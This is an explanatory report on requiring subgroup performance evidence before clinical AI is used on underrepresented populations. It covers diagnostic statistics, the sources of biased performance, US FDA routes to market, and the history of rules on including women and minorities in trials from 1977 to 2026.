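# Requiring subgroup performance evidence before clinical AI is used on underrepresented populations

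## What subgroup evidence is and how clinical AI reaches patients

Clinical AI is software that detects disease, predicts what will happen to a patient or recommends what to do next. Examples include programs that mark possible fractures on X-rays and programs that use hospital records to estimate which patients are likely to get worse overnight. Such software is now common in US hospitals. In a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and 55% used it to help read medical images (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

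Before a clinical AI product goes on sale, its developer normally tests it on a set of patients and compares its output with a reference standard, the best available diagnosis for each patient, such as a biopsy result or the agreed reading of several specialists. The result is usually one figure for all the patients together. That figure can be good even if one group, such as American Indians, hardly appears in the test data. A population is underrepresented when its share of the study data is smaller than its share of the patients on whom hospitals will use the product. A regulator then has to decide whether the product's intended use, the purpose and patients named in its labelling, may include that population.

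Using a clinical AI tool on a group that was not in the study means extrapolating, or applying the results to people who were not studied. Refusing or delaying its use keeps from the group a tool that may work perfectly well for them, and leaves their doctors with whatever they had before. Drug regulators have faced the question of whether to require evidence about the group first, in one form or another, since the 1970s.

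### Three different demands

People who call for evidence in diverse populations may be asking for any of three things, which differ considerably in cost and in what they establish. Representation is how many members of a group a study includes. A study can have excellent representation and still report only one average for all participants. Subgroup reporting means publishing results separately for each group, though a result based on a dozen patients is worth very little. Population-specific validation is the most demanding, because it requires a test large enough to support a claim about performance in one named group.

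The number of patients in a study affects its statistical power, the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. A study with low power may find no difference between men and women even when there is one. Statisticians call a real difference between groups in how well a treatment or test works an interaction, and detecting an interaction generally takes many more patients than measuring an average.

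Studies of radiology AI often meet one of the three demands without meeting all of them. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 validation studies of radiology AI products on the market. In 392 of them, the researchers broke down their patients by sex, age, or race or ethnicity, but in only 77 did they also report the product's performance in those groups. Of 21 datasets for testing tuberculosis detectors, 14 were probably too small to compare even men with women. A single author designed and carried out the review, so the counts may be somewhat off, but almost certainly not by enough to explain the difference between 392 and 77.

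### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which is what a doctor and a patient most want to know after the software flags the patient.

The table below uses an example from *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians* (2025) by Rogers, McCall and colleagues, several of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. They calculate the results of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for 1,000 people at two rates of disease. In the table, the two rates represent two groups.

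| | Group A: 400 of 1,000 have the disease | Group B: 100 of 1,000 have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease, flagged | 360 | 90 |
| Have the disease, missed | 40 | 10 |
| Do not have it, flagged | 120 | 180 |
| Do not have it, cleared | 480 | 720 |
| Sensitivity | 360 of 400 = 90% | 90 of 100 = 90% |
| Specificity | 480 of 600 = 80% | 720 of 900 = 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 360 of 480 = 75% | 90 of 270 = 33% |

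The test performs identically in the two groups, yet a flagged patient in group A has the disease three times out of four and a flagged patient in group B one time in three. The reason is that false alarms come from people without the disease, and group B has more of them. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

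where prevalence is the share of the group who have the disease. So a lower predictive value in one group is not by itself a sign that the software works worse there. It still matters to the patients, since two out of three flagged people in group B will go through follow-up tests for a disease they do not have, and a threshold that suits group A may be a poor choice for them.

Real figures are less clear-cut than those in the table. *Advancing diagnostic equity through artificial intelligence chest radiograph screening for osteoporosis* (2026) reports that, among people under 50, one AI tool's predictive value was between 6.7% and 11.1% in subgroups of women and between 18.2% and 50.0% in subgroups of men. Specificity also varied between the subgroups, so differences in prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

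Overall figures can conceal much larger differences than this. Walston and colleagues found that the published sensitivities of one chest X-ray product, Lunit Insight CXR, averaged 84%, and that women made up 47% of the patients on average. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, and each group's share of them matches its share of all patients. At 84% sensitivity, the product misses 16 of the 100. If all 16 were women, it would find 31 of the 47 women, a sensitivity of 66%. Asian patients typically made up 14% of patients in the datasets that recorded race, so the 16 misses could include all 14 of them, a sensitivity of zero. In general, sensitivity in a group with share x can be as low as 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ x, or zero if that is negative. These are worst cases, not estimates of how the product performs, but the overall figure cannot rule them out.

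### Why performance can differ by group

A model may perform poorly on a group because its training data included too few examples of that group. Training adjusts the model to reduce its total error, and a small group adds little to that total, so the total can be low even if the model does badly on the group. Rogers and colleagues found the same problem with a disease that was rare in their data. They used data from the Strong Heart Study, a long-running study of American Indian communities, to train models to recognise narrowed leg arteries, a condition that 94 of 2,468 participants had. One type of model predicted that nobody had it, which gave it an accuracy of 96% and a sensitivity of zero.

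A group that is scarce in the training data is often scarce in the test data too, which makes it hard to tell whether the software works less well for that group. *Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram* (2023) evaluates software that looks for cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart. It reports the AUC, the chance that the software ranks a patient with the disease above one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was above 0.81 for White and Black patients and 0.66 for Hispanic patients. The cohort in the original study of the software was 93.4% White, which might explain the lower result. But only eight of the Hispanic patients had the disease, and the 95% confidence interval for their AUC ran from 0.42 to 0.90, which includes both a useless test and a very good one.

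In other cases the problem is in the labels the model learned from. Developers need a label for every training patient, and when what they want to predict is hard to record, they use a substitute. If the substitute is a less accurate measure in one group, more data will not help. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) calls this label bias and places it at the first stage of building a model, when developers define what the model will predict.

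The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra-help programmes. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that at the same risk score Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted the cost of their care. Cost is a convenient substitute because many data sets contain it and it needs no cleaning, as Ziad Obermeyer, the lead author, pointed out in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. But the United States spends less on Black patients because access to care is unequal, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick White patients. The researchers estimated that removing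 the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This case is a problem for any rule about subgroup evidence. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so a developer who tested it on each group, with cost as the reference standard, would have found nothing wrong. The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) stresses. The size of the effect may well differ elsewhere, although the mechanism does not depend on the site.

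Measurements can be wrong before the software receives them. The pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through a fingertip, reads too high more often in patients with dark skin. An AI system that uses these readings will underestimate how ill some of those patients are, even if its developers trained it on many such patients. If the readings also serve as the reference standard, testing by group will not reveal the error.

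Disease may also look different between groups. Redness is a common sign of trouble in a surgical wound, and it is harder to see on dark skin. *Wound imaging software and digital platform to assist review of surgical wounds* describes an AI system that assesses patients' own smartphone photographs. Among wounds without a problem, it correctly cleared 86% for redness or discolouration in people with dark skin and 77% in people with light skin. This measure, specificity, tends to rise as sensitivity falls, as the researchers note, so the higher figure for dark skin may mean only that the system reported redness less often there, whether or not the wound had a problem. That could happen because redness is harder to see on dark skin or because the system was trained on too few photographs of dark skin, and these figures cannot show which.

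Hospitals differ in their equipment and in the patients they treat, so a difference in performance between sites can look like a difference between patient groups, or hide one. Performance can vary widely between data sources. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* (2026) reports that a model for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, found 58.3% of cases in one collection of recordings and 99.2% in another. Its specificity was 99.3% in the first and 89.7% in the second. By contrast, *Deep Learning-Based Algorithm for Automatic Detection of Pulmonary Embolism* (2023) reports that an algorithm for detecting blood clots in the lungs kept its sensitivity between 86.7% and 100% across scanner makers, US regions, ages and both sexes. A 2025 FDA draft guidance treats clinical site and equipment as subgroups worth analysing, along with sex, age, race and ethnicity, according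 to a summary on the legal site Mondaq.

### Routes to market in the United States

FDA can ask for evidence only about software that comes before it as a medical device. FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes the three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, the developer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate, in intended use, technology and, as needed, performance. De Novo is for a new kind of device that has low or moderate risk and no predicate. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the highest-risk devices and requires valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

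Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were PMAs. The 510(k) route is also the quickest. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) reports a median review time of 134 days for 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for PMA among AI devices up to mid-2024. The 510(k) standard is comparative, though, and a reviewer can learn little about a group by comparing a device with a predicate whose developer never tested it on that group. De Novo decisions have more influence than their number suggests, because later products can use a De Novo device as their predicate. In Alshahrani's count, 22 of the 40 grants opened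 product categories in which FDA then cleared 181 more devices.

Some clinical AI takes none of these routes. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including some that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must use ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results, and offer recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to check the basis for them rather than rely on the software. If a tool fails only because it gives one recommendation instead of several, and only one is clinically appropriate, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Faruq and Deoras (2026), of FDA, give examples in *Clinical Decision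 Support Software, Final Guidance*. A score that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test falls under this non-enforcement policy. The same score for the next 24 hours remains under FDA's device oversight, as does an alarm for sepsis or stroke.

Hospitals also build models for their own wards, ordinarily without applying to FDA first. In the survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 55% of the hospitals with predictive AI had some that they had developed themselves. In 2025, 77% of hospitals already used generative AI, most often to write up consultations, yet FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses it by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

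For software outside the three routes, evidence about a group has to come from elsewhere. It could come from local validation, in which a hospital tests the system on its own patients before or during use. It could also come from post-market surveillance, the collection of evidence on a product's safety and performance after it is on sale, although FDA's usual reporting duties do not apply to software that is not a device. FDA advises vendors of exempt software to describe their validation studies so that clinicians can see in which sub-populations performance is untested or highly variable. This advice is not binding, and a vendor may find another way to let clinicians check the basis of a recommendation.

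## Rules on women and minorities in drug research, 1977 to 2026

Two federal agencies write most of the American rules on who takes part in drug research. FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, so its rules apply to companies seeking approval. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the country's academic medical research, so its rules apply to scientists seeking its funding. Statutes and regulations are binding, but guidances, which FDA used to call guidelines, are not. FDA's *Evaluation of Sex Differences in Clinical Investigations* (2025) explains that guidances generally create no enforceable duties and that "should" in them means a recommendation.

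### The 1977 guideline and the first reversals

In phase 1 of a drug trial, researchers give a new drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what doses they tolerate. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in one or two hundred patients, and phase 3 gathers firmer evidence from many more. In September 1977 the FDA published general guidelines for these trials, reprinted for a Senate committee in *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry* (Lemke, 1979). The FDA advised researchers to leave women who could become pregnant out of phase 1 in most cases, along with children and seriously ill patients.

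According to FDA's *Gender Studies in Product Development*, the exclusion also covered early phase 2 trials. It lasted until the company had tested the drug for reproductive harm in animals and had some evidence that the drug worked. It applied to all premenopausal women who could become pregnant, except those with life-threatening diseases. FDA had in mind thalidomide, which had caused birth defects in Europe, and DES, which had also harmed children in the womb. Early trials often started before the animal studies were complete, and they offered participants no clear medical benefit to weigh against the risk to a fetus.

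FDA wrote in the foreword that the guidelines were not mandatory, either for continuing a trial or for getting a drug approved. But it also promised to accept research that companies began in good faith under them, so companies that excluded women had an assurance that companies enrolling them lacked. Women's health advocates later argued that the policy had also discouraged companies from enrolling women in later trials, where FDA had not advised against it. One of the guidelines' own principles for a sound trial was to show that its participants were comparable with the people likely to take the drug. Leaving most younger women out of the early phases worked against that principle, since researchers use early trials to choose the doses for later ones.

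FDA first required subgroup analysis in 1985. According to FDA's *Regulations, Guidance, and Reports related to Women's Health*, a regulation that year required companies applying for approval to analyse their data for children, older people and patients with kidney failure, in case these groups needed different doses. The regulation left out sex and race, which FDA added in 1988 as a recommendation rather than a requirement.

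In 1986, NIH adopted a policy on including women and minorities in the research it funded. FDA's account calls this a requirement. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the policy in 1990. Its report, *Problems in Implementing Policy on Women in Study Populations*, calls it a policy to encourage the inclusion of women. "Encourage" fits GAO's findings better, because GAO found that NIH had not communicated the policy well to its own staff or to researchers, and had applied it inconsistently at a key stage of reviewing grant applications. The policy covered only outside scientists, and NIH's own laboratories had no such policy.

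According to the National Academies' *Women's Participation in Clinical Research*, a public outcry followed, and members of Congress responded with a bill, the Women's Health Equity Act. The press singled out large trials that had enrolled only men, such as the Physicians' Health Study. NIH's record-keeping made it hard to determine how far the agency had excluded women overall.

GAO next examined new drugs that FDA had approved between January 1988 and June 1991. It concluded that companies had enrolled too few women, given how many women had the diseases in question, and had often not analysed whether the sexes responded differently. *FDA Needs To Ensure More Study of Gender Differences* (1992) recommended that FDA tell companies how to determine when a trial has enough women to assess differences, and require them to analyse their data by gender. FDA instructed its reviewers to ask for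 missing analyses, wrote to manufacturers in March 1993 and published a new guideline that July. GAO marked both recommendations as implemented, although the second had called for a requirement and the guideline was not binding.

### The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993

On 10 June 1993 the NIH policy became law. The text, reproduced in the Institute of Medicine's *Women and Health Research* (1994), requires the Director of NIH to ensure that women take part in each clinical research project that NIH conducts or supports, and that members of minority groups take part in such research. The Director may make exceptions where including a group would be inappropriate for the participants' health or the purpose of the research, or in other circumstances the Director designates. NIH must also run outreach programmes to recruit both groups.

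Researchers may not leave a group out of a clinical trial because of cost. In other clinical research, such as surveys, they may consider cost only if they already have, or are getting, data of comparable quality about the group from elsewhere. They may, however, leave a group out of a trial if substantial scientific data show that the effects under study do not differ significantly between that group and the other participants.

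The Act's most ambitious clause requires the Director to ensure that any clinical trial including women or members of minority groups has a design sufficient for "a valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects them differently from other participants. The Act defines minority groups to include their subpopulations. Read literally, the clause might require every trial to be large enough to detect a difference in the treatment's effect for women, for each minority group and for each of its subpopulations, whatever the cost, and few trials could meet that standard.

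NIH's current policy, NIH (2025), defines a valid analysis as an unbiased assessment that will on average yield the correct estimate of the difference between two groups. The analysis does not need high statistical power, but researchers must assign participants to treatments by an unbiased process such as randomisation, evaluate the outcomes without bias, and use sound statistical methods to compare the groups. NIH applies the requirement only to phase 3 trials, which usually have several hundred participants or more, whereas the Act refers to any clinical trial.

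An unbiased estimate can be too imprecise to be useful. Suppose a trial has 2,000 participants, 100 of them American Indians, and researchers randomly give half of each group a drug that cuts the death rate from 20% to 15%. The estimate for the American Indian participants will be right on average, but in a single trial its margin of error will be about 15 percentage points either way, three times the size of the effect. The researchers could not tell whether the drug helped these participants, did nothing or harmed them, yet the analysis would still be valid under NIH's definition. That definition does keep trials affordable, and researchers can combine unbiased estimates from several small groups into a more precise one if the estimates are published.

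What a phase 3 trial must do depends on what earlier studies found:

- If they strongly support an important difference between groups, the trial must be able to answer a separate main question for each group, with enough participants in each.
- If they strongly support the absence of a difference, NIH does not require researchers to select participants by sex or race, though it encourages them to include and analyse the groups.
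- If they settle the matter neither way, the trial must include enough women and minority participants for a valid analysis, without high power.

Only the requirement in the first case amounts to population-specific validation. That case applies when earlier research has found good evidence of a difference, which is unlikely if the research left the group out. An underrepresented population will therefore usually fall under the third case, which has the weaker requirement.

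The main sanction applies before research begins. Since fiscal year 1995, the Act has barred the Director from approving any clinical research proposal that does not specify how it will comply. Peer reviewers, the outside scientists who judge applications, rate each plan for including women and minorities as acceptable or unacceptable, according to NIH's *Inclusion of Women and Minorities as Participants in Research Involving Human Subjects*. GAO's *NIH Has Increased Its Efforts to Include Women in Research*, a 2000 follow-up, reports that reviewers had come to treat inclusion as part of a proposal's scientific merit, which affects its eligibility for funding.

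Researchers face less pressure after they receive the funding. They must report each year on whom they have enrolled, and those running phase 3 trials must also report their progress on the analyses that NIH requires as a condition of the award. The Act sets no penalty for researchers who recruit fewer women or minority patients than they promised in their plan.

### FDA's 1993 reversal and the 1998 rule

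FDA withdrew the 1977 exclusion in July 1993. Ruth Merkatz, who directed its Office of Women's Health, later explained the ethical objections at a workshop. Under the policy, FDA had assumed that women could not take steps to avoid pregnancy, and had decided on their behalf that protecting a fetus outweighed any other interest they might have. The new guideline relies instead on informed consent, contraception and pregnancy tests. According to FDA (1993), it would help ensure that companies studied drugs in the full range of patients who would receive them.

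The change did not remove every reason for keeping women out of trials. Janice Bush of the Janssen Research Foundation, the research arm of a drug company, told the same workshop that few trial participants had brought substantial claims, but that in many states a child harmed by a parent's decision to join a trial could sue on reaching adulthood. Theresa McGovern of the HIV Law Project described trials that had excluded HIV-positive women. Their disease was life-threatening, so even the 1977 guideline had not called for excluding them from early trials.

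In its 1993 guideline, FDA said it expected an application for approval to include a reasonable representation of the patients who will take the drug, and an analysis of safety and effectiveness by sex. Robert Temple, a senior FDA drug official, emphasised that this did not mean rigid quotas. Companies may pool data from several trials for the analysis. Because they do this after the trials are finished, the analysis describes differences and does not test a hypothesis. FDA also recommended comparing drug levels in men's and women's blood, which can show, without a large effectiveness trial, whether the sexes absorb or clear the drug differently.

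Although the guideline is only advice, FDA can refuse to file an application if the company has not evaluated the drug in "pertinent subsets" of patients, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials. Refusing to file means returning the application without a full review. The information sheet from 2025 goes further and says that FDA requires a fair representation of both sexes in trials. It cites no regulation for this, and in the 1990s FDA acknowledged that its regulations did not require particular groups of patients in particular trials.

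In 1998, a binding regulation known as the "Demographic Rule" followed. It requires companies applying for a drug's approval to present effectiveness and safety data by sex, age and race, and to identify any group that needs a different dose. A companion change requires annual reports during the drug's development to break down trial participants in the same way. The rule does not require companies to enrol any particular group, so a company whose trials included only four Black patients complies by presenting the results for those four.

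FDA's one binding rule on enrolment from this period took effect in 2000. It allows FDA to place a clinical hold, which stops a study, on research into a serious or life-threatening disease if the company excludes men or women because they could have children. According to BioCentury's *New FDA rule on clinical trial subjects*, FDA made exceptions for questions relevant to only one sex, and for a study in men if the company was planning or running another open to women who could become pregnant. A company can comply with the rule and still enrol very few women.

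### Publishing the results

Unlike these rules, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires those running most drug and device trials after phase 1 to post basic results publicly, on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov. Hlávka (2022), in *Key Trends in Demographic Diversity in Clinical Trials*, notes that a rule in force since January 2017 also requires them to post participants' age and sex, and their race and ethnicity if the researchers collected it. The posted results therefore show who took part, but not necessarily how well the treatment worked in each group.

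In 2012 Congress asked FDA to report on whether companies were enrolling and analysing demographic subgroups and whether the public could see the results. FDA published the report in 2013 and an action plan in 2014. It also publishes Drug Trials Snapshots, short summaries of who took part in the trials behind newly approved drugs. Hlávka used them to compare 290 approvals from 2014 to 2021. Under the programme, companies only have to supply the data they already give FDA. Because a Snapshot comes out after approval, one that shows poor representation does not keep the drug off the market.

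The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed some clinical software from FDA's authority, also changed the NIH rules. The advisory councils of NIH's institutes now report on compliance every three years instead of every two. To carry out the Act, NIH has since late 2017 also required researchers to post the results of their valid analyses, by sex and by race or ethnicity, on ClinicalTrials.gov. This applies to NIH-funded phase 3 trials covered by the 2007 law, which are generally trials of products that FDA regulates. A trial of a counselling programme would not normally be covered. NIH strongly encourages researchers to include the same results in journal articles but does not require it.

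### Diversity action plans

Earlier rules let companies decide how many people from each group to enrol. In April 2022 FDA published draft guidance recommending that they write plans for enrolling racial and ethnic minorities, and that December Congress required such plans in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The requirement covers phase 3 and other pivotal drug trials, on which approval mainly rests, and certain studies of devices, the legal category that includes much clinical AI. In a diversity action plan, the company states its enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity, its reasons for them and how it intends to meet them. FDA may grant waivers. Congress set no minimum enrolment and no penalty for missing the goals.

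FDORA gave FDA a year to publish draft guidance on the form and content of the plans. Miessler, in *FDA Delivers Long-Anticipated Guidance on Diversity Action Plans*, reported that FDA missed this deadline by a wide margin. The draft appeared in June 2024, with 90 days for comments. The final version was due nine months after the comment period ended, in late June 2025.

In January 2025 FDA took the draft off its website after President Trump ordered federal agencies to end diversity programmes. A court later ordered the health department to restore the site as it was on 29 January 2025, and the draft came back. FDA's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) now carries a banner in which the department rejects the page and says it "does not reflect reality." The court order did not require FDA to finish the guidance. FDA had not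 issued a final version by the end of June 2025, and in August 2026 it still labelled the document a draft, "Not for implementation."

The duty to submit a plan cannot begin without the missing guidance. MLO's *FDA guidance provides new details on diversity action plans* explains that companies owe a plan only for studies that start enrolling at least 180 days after FDA publishes the final version. Had FDA met the deadline, plans would have become compulsory for studies starting in late December 2025. When the draft disappeared, AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order* pointed out that the provisions remained in the statute, but they have no date from which they apply. FDA could therefore keep the duty from taking effect without repealing or suspending it. Any law on clinical AI that starts only when an agency has issued guidance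 would have the same weakness.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The older NIH rules stayed almost intact through the same change of policy. In July 2025 NIH revised its inclusion policy, mainly to replace "sex/gender" with "sex", as a presidential order required, and to update its racial and ethnic categories. The policy still requires studies to include women and minorities, limits the use of cost as a reason to exclude them, and keeps its definition of valid analysis. This may be because Congress wrote the main duties into law in 1993, effective for new proposals from fiscal year 1995, so NIH could change the wording but not drop the duties.

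FDA's recent documents are all guidances. FDA's *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (December 2025), a final guidance, applies to drugs and biological products but not to devices. It recommends enrolling a population that resembles the patients likely to take the drug in sex, race, ethnicity, age, place of residence, weight, disability and other illnesses. For example, it advises companies to avoid automatically excluding older patients or people who take other medicines, and to make trials less of a burden by requiring fewer visits. It replaces a 2020 guidance that had much the same aims and included the word "diversity" in its title.

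King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025), a law firm's analysis, finds that the new version of the guidance doesn't mention diversity or require diversity action plans, but does recommend enrolling enough women to detect clinically meaningful differences from men. The firm's main criticism is that FDA still does not explain how it will tell a real difference between subgroups from chance, and by default recommends or requires further studies after approval, when doctors are already prescribing the drug to the subgroup concerned.

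A second document, FDA's draft guidance *Study of Sex Differences in the Clinical Evaluation of Medical Products* (2025), covers devices as well as drugs. FDA dated it December 2025, though it is often dated to January 2026, when the trade press reported it. It recommends enrolling more women, analysing results by sex and including those results in applications to FDA, and the same principles apply to men where they are the underrepresented sex. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references*, found that FDA had removed the discussion of gender and intersex traits that appeared in a January 2025 draft, along with technical standards for organising trial data. The 1993 guideline remains in place until the December 2025 draft is made final and replaces it.

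In July 2026 FDA finalised three guidances on who may join cancer trials (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). They cover patients' general fitness, the waiting time after earlier treatment, and laboratory test results. None sets a target for any demographic group, but FDA expects looser criteria to produce results that better represent the patients who will use the drug. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility*, one of FDA's reasons is that overly strict laboratory limits can make trial populations less diverse.

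### The rules by demand and sanction

| Rule | Who must act | Type of demand | If they ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guideline, 1977 | Drug companies | Exclusion of women who could become pregnant from early trials | Nothing; advice only |
| NIH policy, 1986 | Outside researchers with NIH money | Enrolment | Little; NIH applied the policy inconsistently |
| NIH Revitalization Act, 1993 | NIH, and through it the researchers it funds | Enrolment; analysis in phase 3 trials | NIH may not fund the proposal |
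| FDA guideline, 1993 | Drug companies | Enrolment and analysis by sex | Advice only, but FDA may refuse to file an application without the analysis |
| FDA Demographic Rule, 1998 | Companies applying for drug approval | Analysis by sex, age and race | FDA may refuse to file the application |
| FDA clinical-hold rule, 2000 | Companies studying serious or life-threatening diseases | Enrolment: no exclusion for being able to have children | FDA may stop the study |
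| ClinicalTrials.gov rule, 2017 | Those running most drug and device trials after phase 1 | Publication of who took part | Fines, or loss of federal grant money |
| NIH amendment, 2017 | Researchers running NIH-funded phase 3 trials of products FDA regulates | Publication of results by sex and by race or ethnicity | Breach of the terms of the award |
| Drug Trials Snapshots | FDA itself | Publication of who took part | Nothing for companies |
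| FDORA, 2022 | Companies running pivotal drug trials and certain device studies | Enrolment: a plan with the company's own goals | Nothing; the duty has not begun |
| FDA guidance on participation, 2025 | Drug companies | Enrolment and analysis | Nothing; advice only |
| FDA draft on sex differences, 2025 | Drug and device companies | Enrolment and analysis by sex | Nothing; draft advice |

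## What regulators ask of clinical AI

In the United States, the binding rules on medical devices are general, and most of what FDA has written about patient groups is advice. FDA regulations require a developer to validate its device by confirming, with objective evidence, that it consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. They also require labelling that lets a licensed practitioner use the device safely for that purpose. If the intended use covers all adults, these duties arguably extend to every group of adults, but neither regulation specifies a group or a number of patients. Nearly all AI devices go through 510(k) review. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA generally does not check compliance with its quality rules, which include the validation duty, when it reviews a 510(k) submission.

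FDA can set more specific binding requirements for a single type of device. When it grants a De Novo request, it may attach special controls, which are conditions that later devices of the same type must also meet. Special controls can cover testing and labelling, so FDA could use them to require performance results by subgroup. Because many 510(k) devices follow from a few De Novo grants, such a requirement could apply to a whole product category. It would not apply to older categories unless FDA changed their controls too.

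### The 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's detailed recommendations on subgroups are in its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, dated 7 January 2025. The guidance covers applications by all three routes to market, and one of its stated aims is evidence on whether a device benefits people of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages similarly. Like any guidance, it is not binding.

FDA advises developers first to make sure that the test data sufficiently represent the patients named in the intended use. Developers should describe those data by sex, age, race, ethnicity, height, weight, disease severity and type, and the equipment and hospitals that produced them. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. One hospital is generally not enough, and FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Developers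 who test on foreign patients should explain how those patients and their medical care compare with those in the United States.

The FDA gives this advice because a model can learn something unrelated to the disease. For instance, if every photograph of a melanoma in the training data includes a ruler, the model may learn to recognise rulers. If the test photographs have the same flaw, the model will score well and the developer will not notice. Similarly, if one patient group comes mostly from a hospital that contributes data on sicker patients, the model may treat signs of belonging to that group as signs of disease.

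A representative test set may include too few people from a small group to show how well the AI works for them. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the intended patients and one patient in ten has the disease. A representative test set of 2,000 people would include 20 members of the group, two of them with the disease, so the measured sensitivity for the group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. For a more precise estimate, the developer would have to oversample the group. Using three sites in different regions also does not guarantee a diverse mix of patients, since all three might serve mostly White communities.

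FDA recommends that developers plan their subgroup analyses before the test. The subgroups should generally include sex, age, race and ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment, and sometimes the skill of the person using the device. FDA recommends these analyses because an overall result can hide poor results in some subgroups, as the Lunit figures illustrated.

The recommended size of these subgroups depends on what the developer claims. If the developer makes a specific claim about performance in a subgroup, FDA recommends including enough patients for adequate statistical power and a statistically significant result. Otherwise, the subgroup needs no particular power, but the developer should try to include "reasonable numbers" of patients, which FDA does not quantify, so that the results are meaningful.

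FDA's draft recommends representation and subgroup reporting for all developers, but population-specific validation only for those who choose to make a claim about a group. NIH's policy on phase 3 trials has a similar structure, but its stricter standard applies when there is strong earlier evidence of a difference between groups. Under FDA's draft, a company whose label says "adults" has made no specific claim about Hispanic adults, so it can test the product on a handful of them, and doctors may then use it on all of them. This seems to me the draft's main weakness in protecting underrepresented populations.

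In the draft, FDA recommends reporting a confidence interval with every performance estimate, including in the labelling that doctors see. If software finds nine of ten patients with a disease in some group, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. A doctor who sees only the 90% may think the product works well for the group, when it might miss almost half of the cases.

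The labelling should also give performance across important subgroups, the demographic make-up of the training data, and known limitations. If a product lets a hospital choose the threshold at which the software flags a patient, FDA recommends giving subgroup results at each setting where applicable.

A developer may put this information in a model card, a short summary of what a model is for, who should use it and what evidence supports it. FDA provides an example and a completed version but does not require developers to use the format.

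Many records lack race or ethnicity, and FDA accepts that some patient characteristics will not be available. When they are missing, the developer should explain why, justify using the data anyway and describe how it has controlled the risks of having no demographic analysis. This is a sensible concession for archived images, but it also lets a developer submit a product without any results by race.

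Two other recommendations concern problems that testing by group may miss. The reference standard should reflect the clinical task, and the developer should describe the standard's uncertainty. That would count against using the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, as in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. FDA also distinguishes the software's performance alone from that of the clinician and software together. For imaging software that assists doctors, the main evidence is typically a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same kind of images with and without the software. Results for the software alone may not show how patients in a group will fare, because a doctor might catch the cases that the software misses in that group, or might trust the software and miss them too.

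FDA warns that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for that group and affect how broad the device's intended population can be.

### Whether FDA has finalised the draft

FDA had not finalised the guidance by early October 2026, some 21 months after publishing the draft. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the guidances that the agency's device centre hoped to publish in the year to 30 September 2026. The list put the AI guidance on its B-list, for documents that the centre will publish if resources permit.

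FDA's next agenda, published on 1 October, moved the guidance up to the top priorities for the following 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Priority guidance can still be delayed, since the new list includes a document held over from the year before. Final guidance on pulse oximeters is on the second-tier list.

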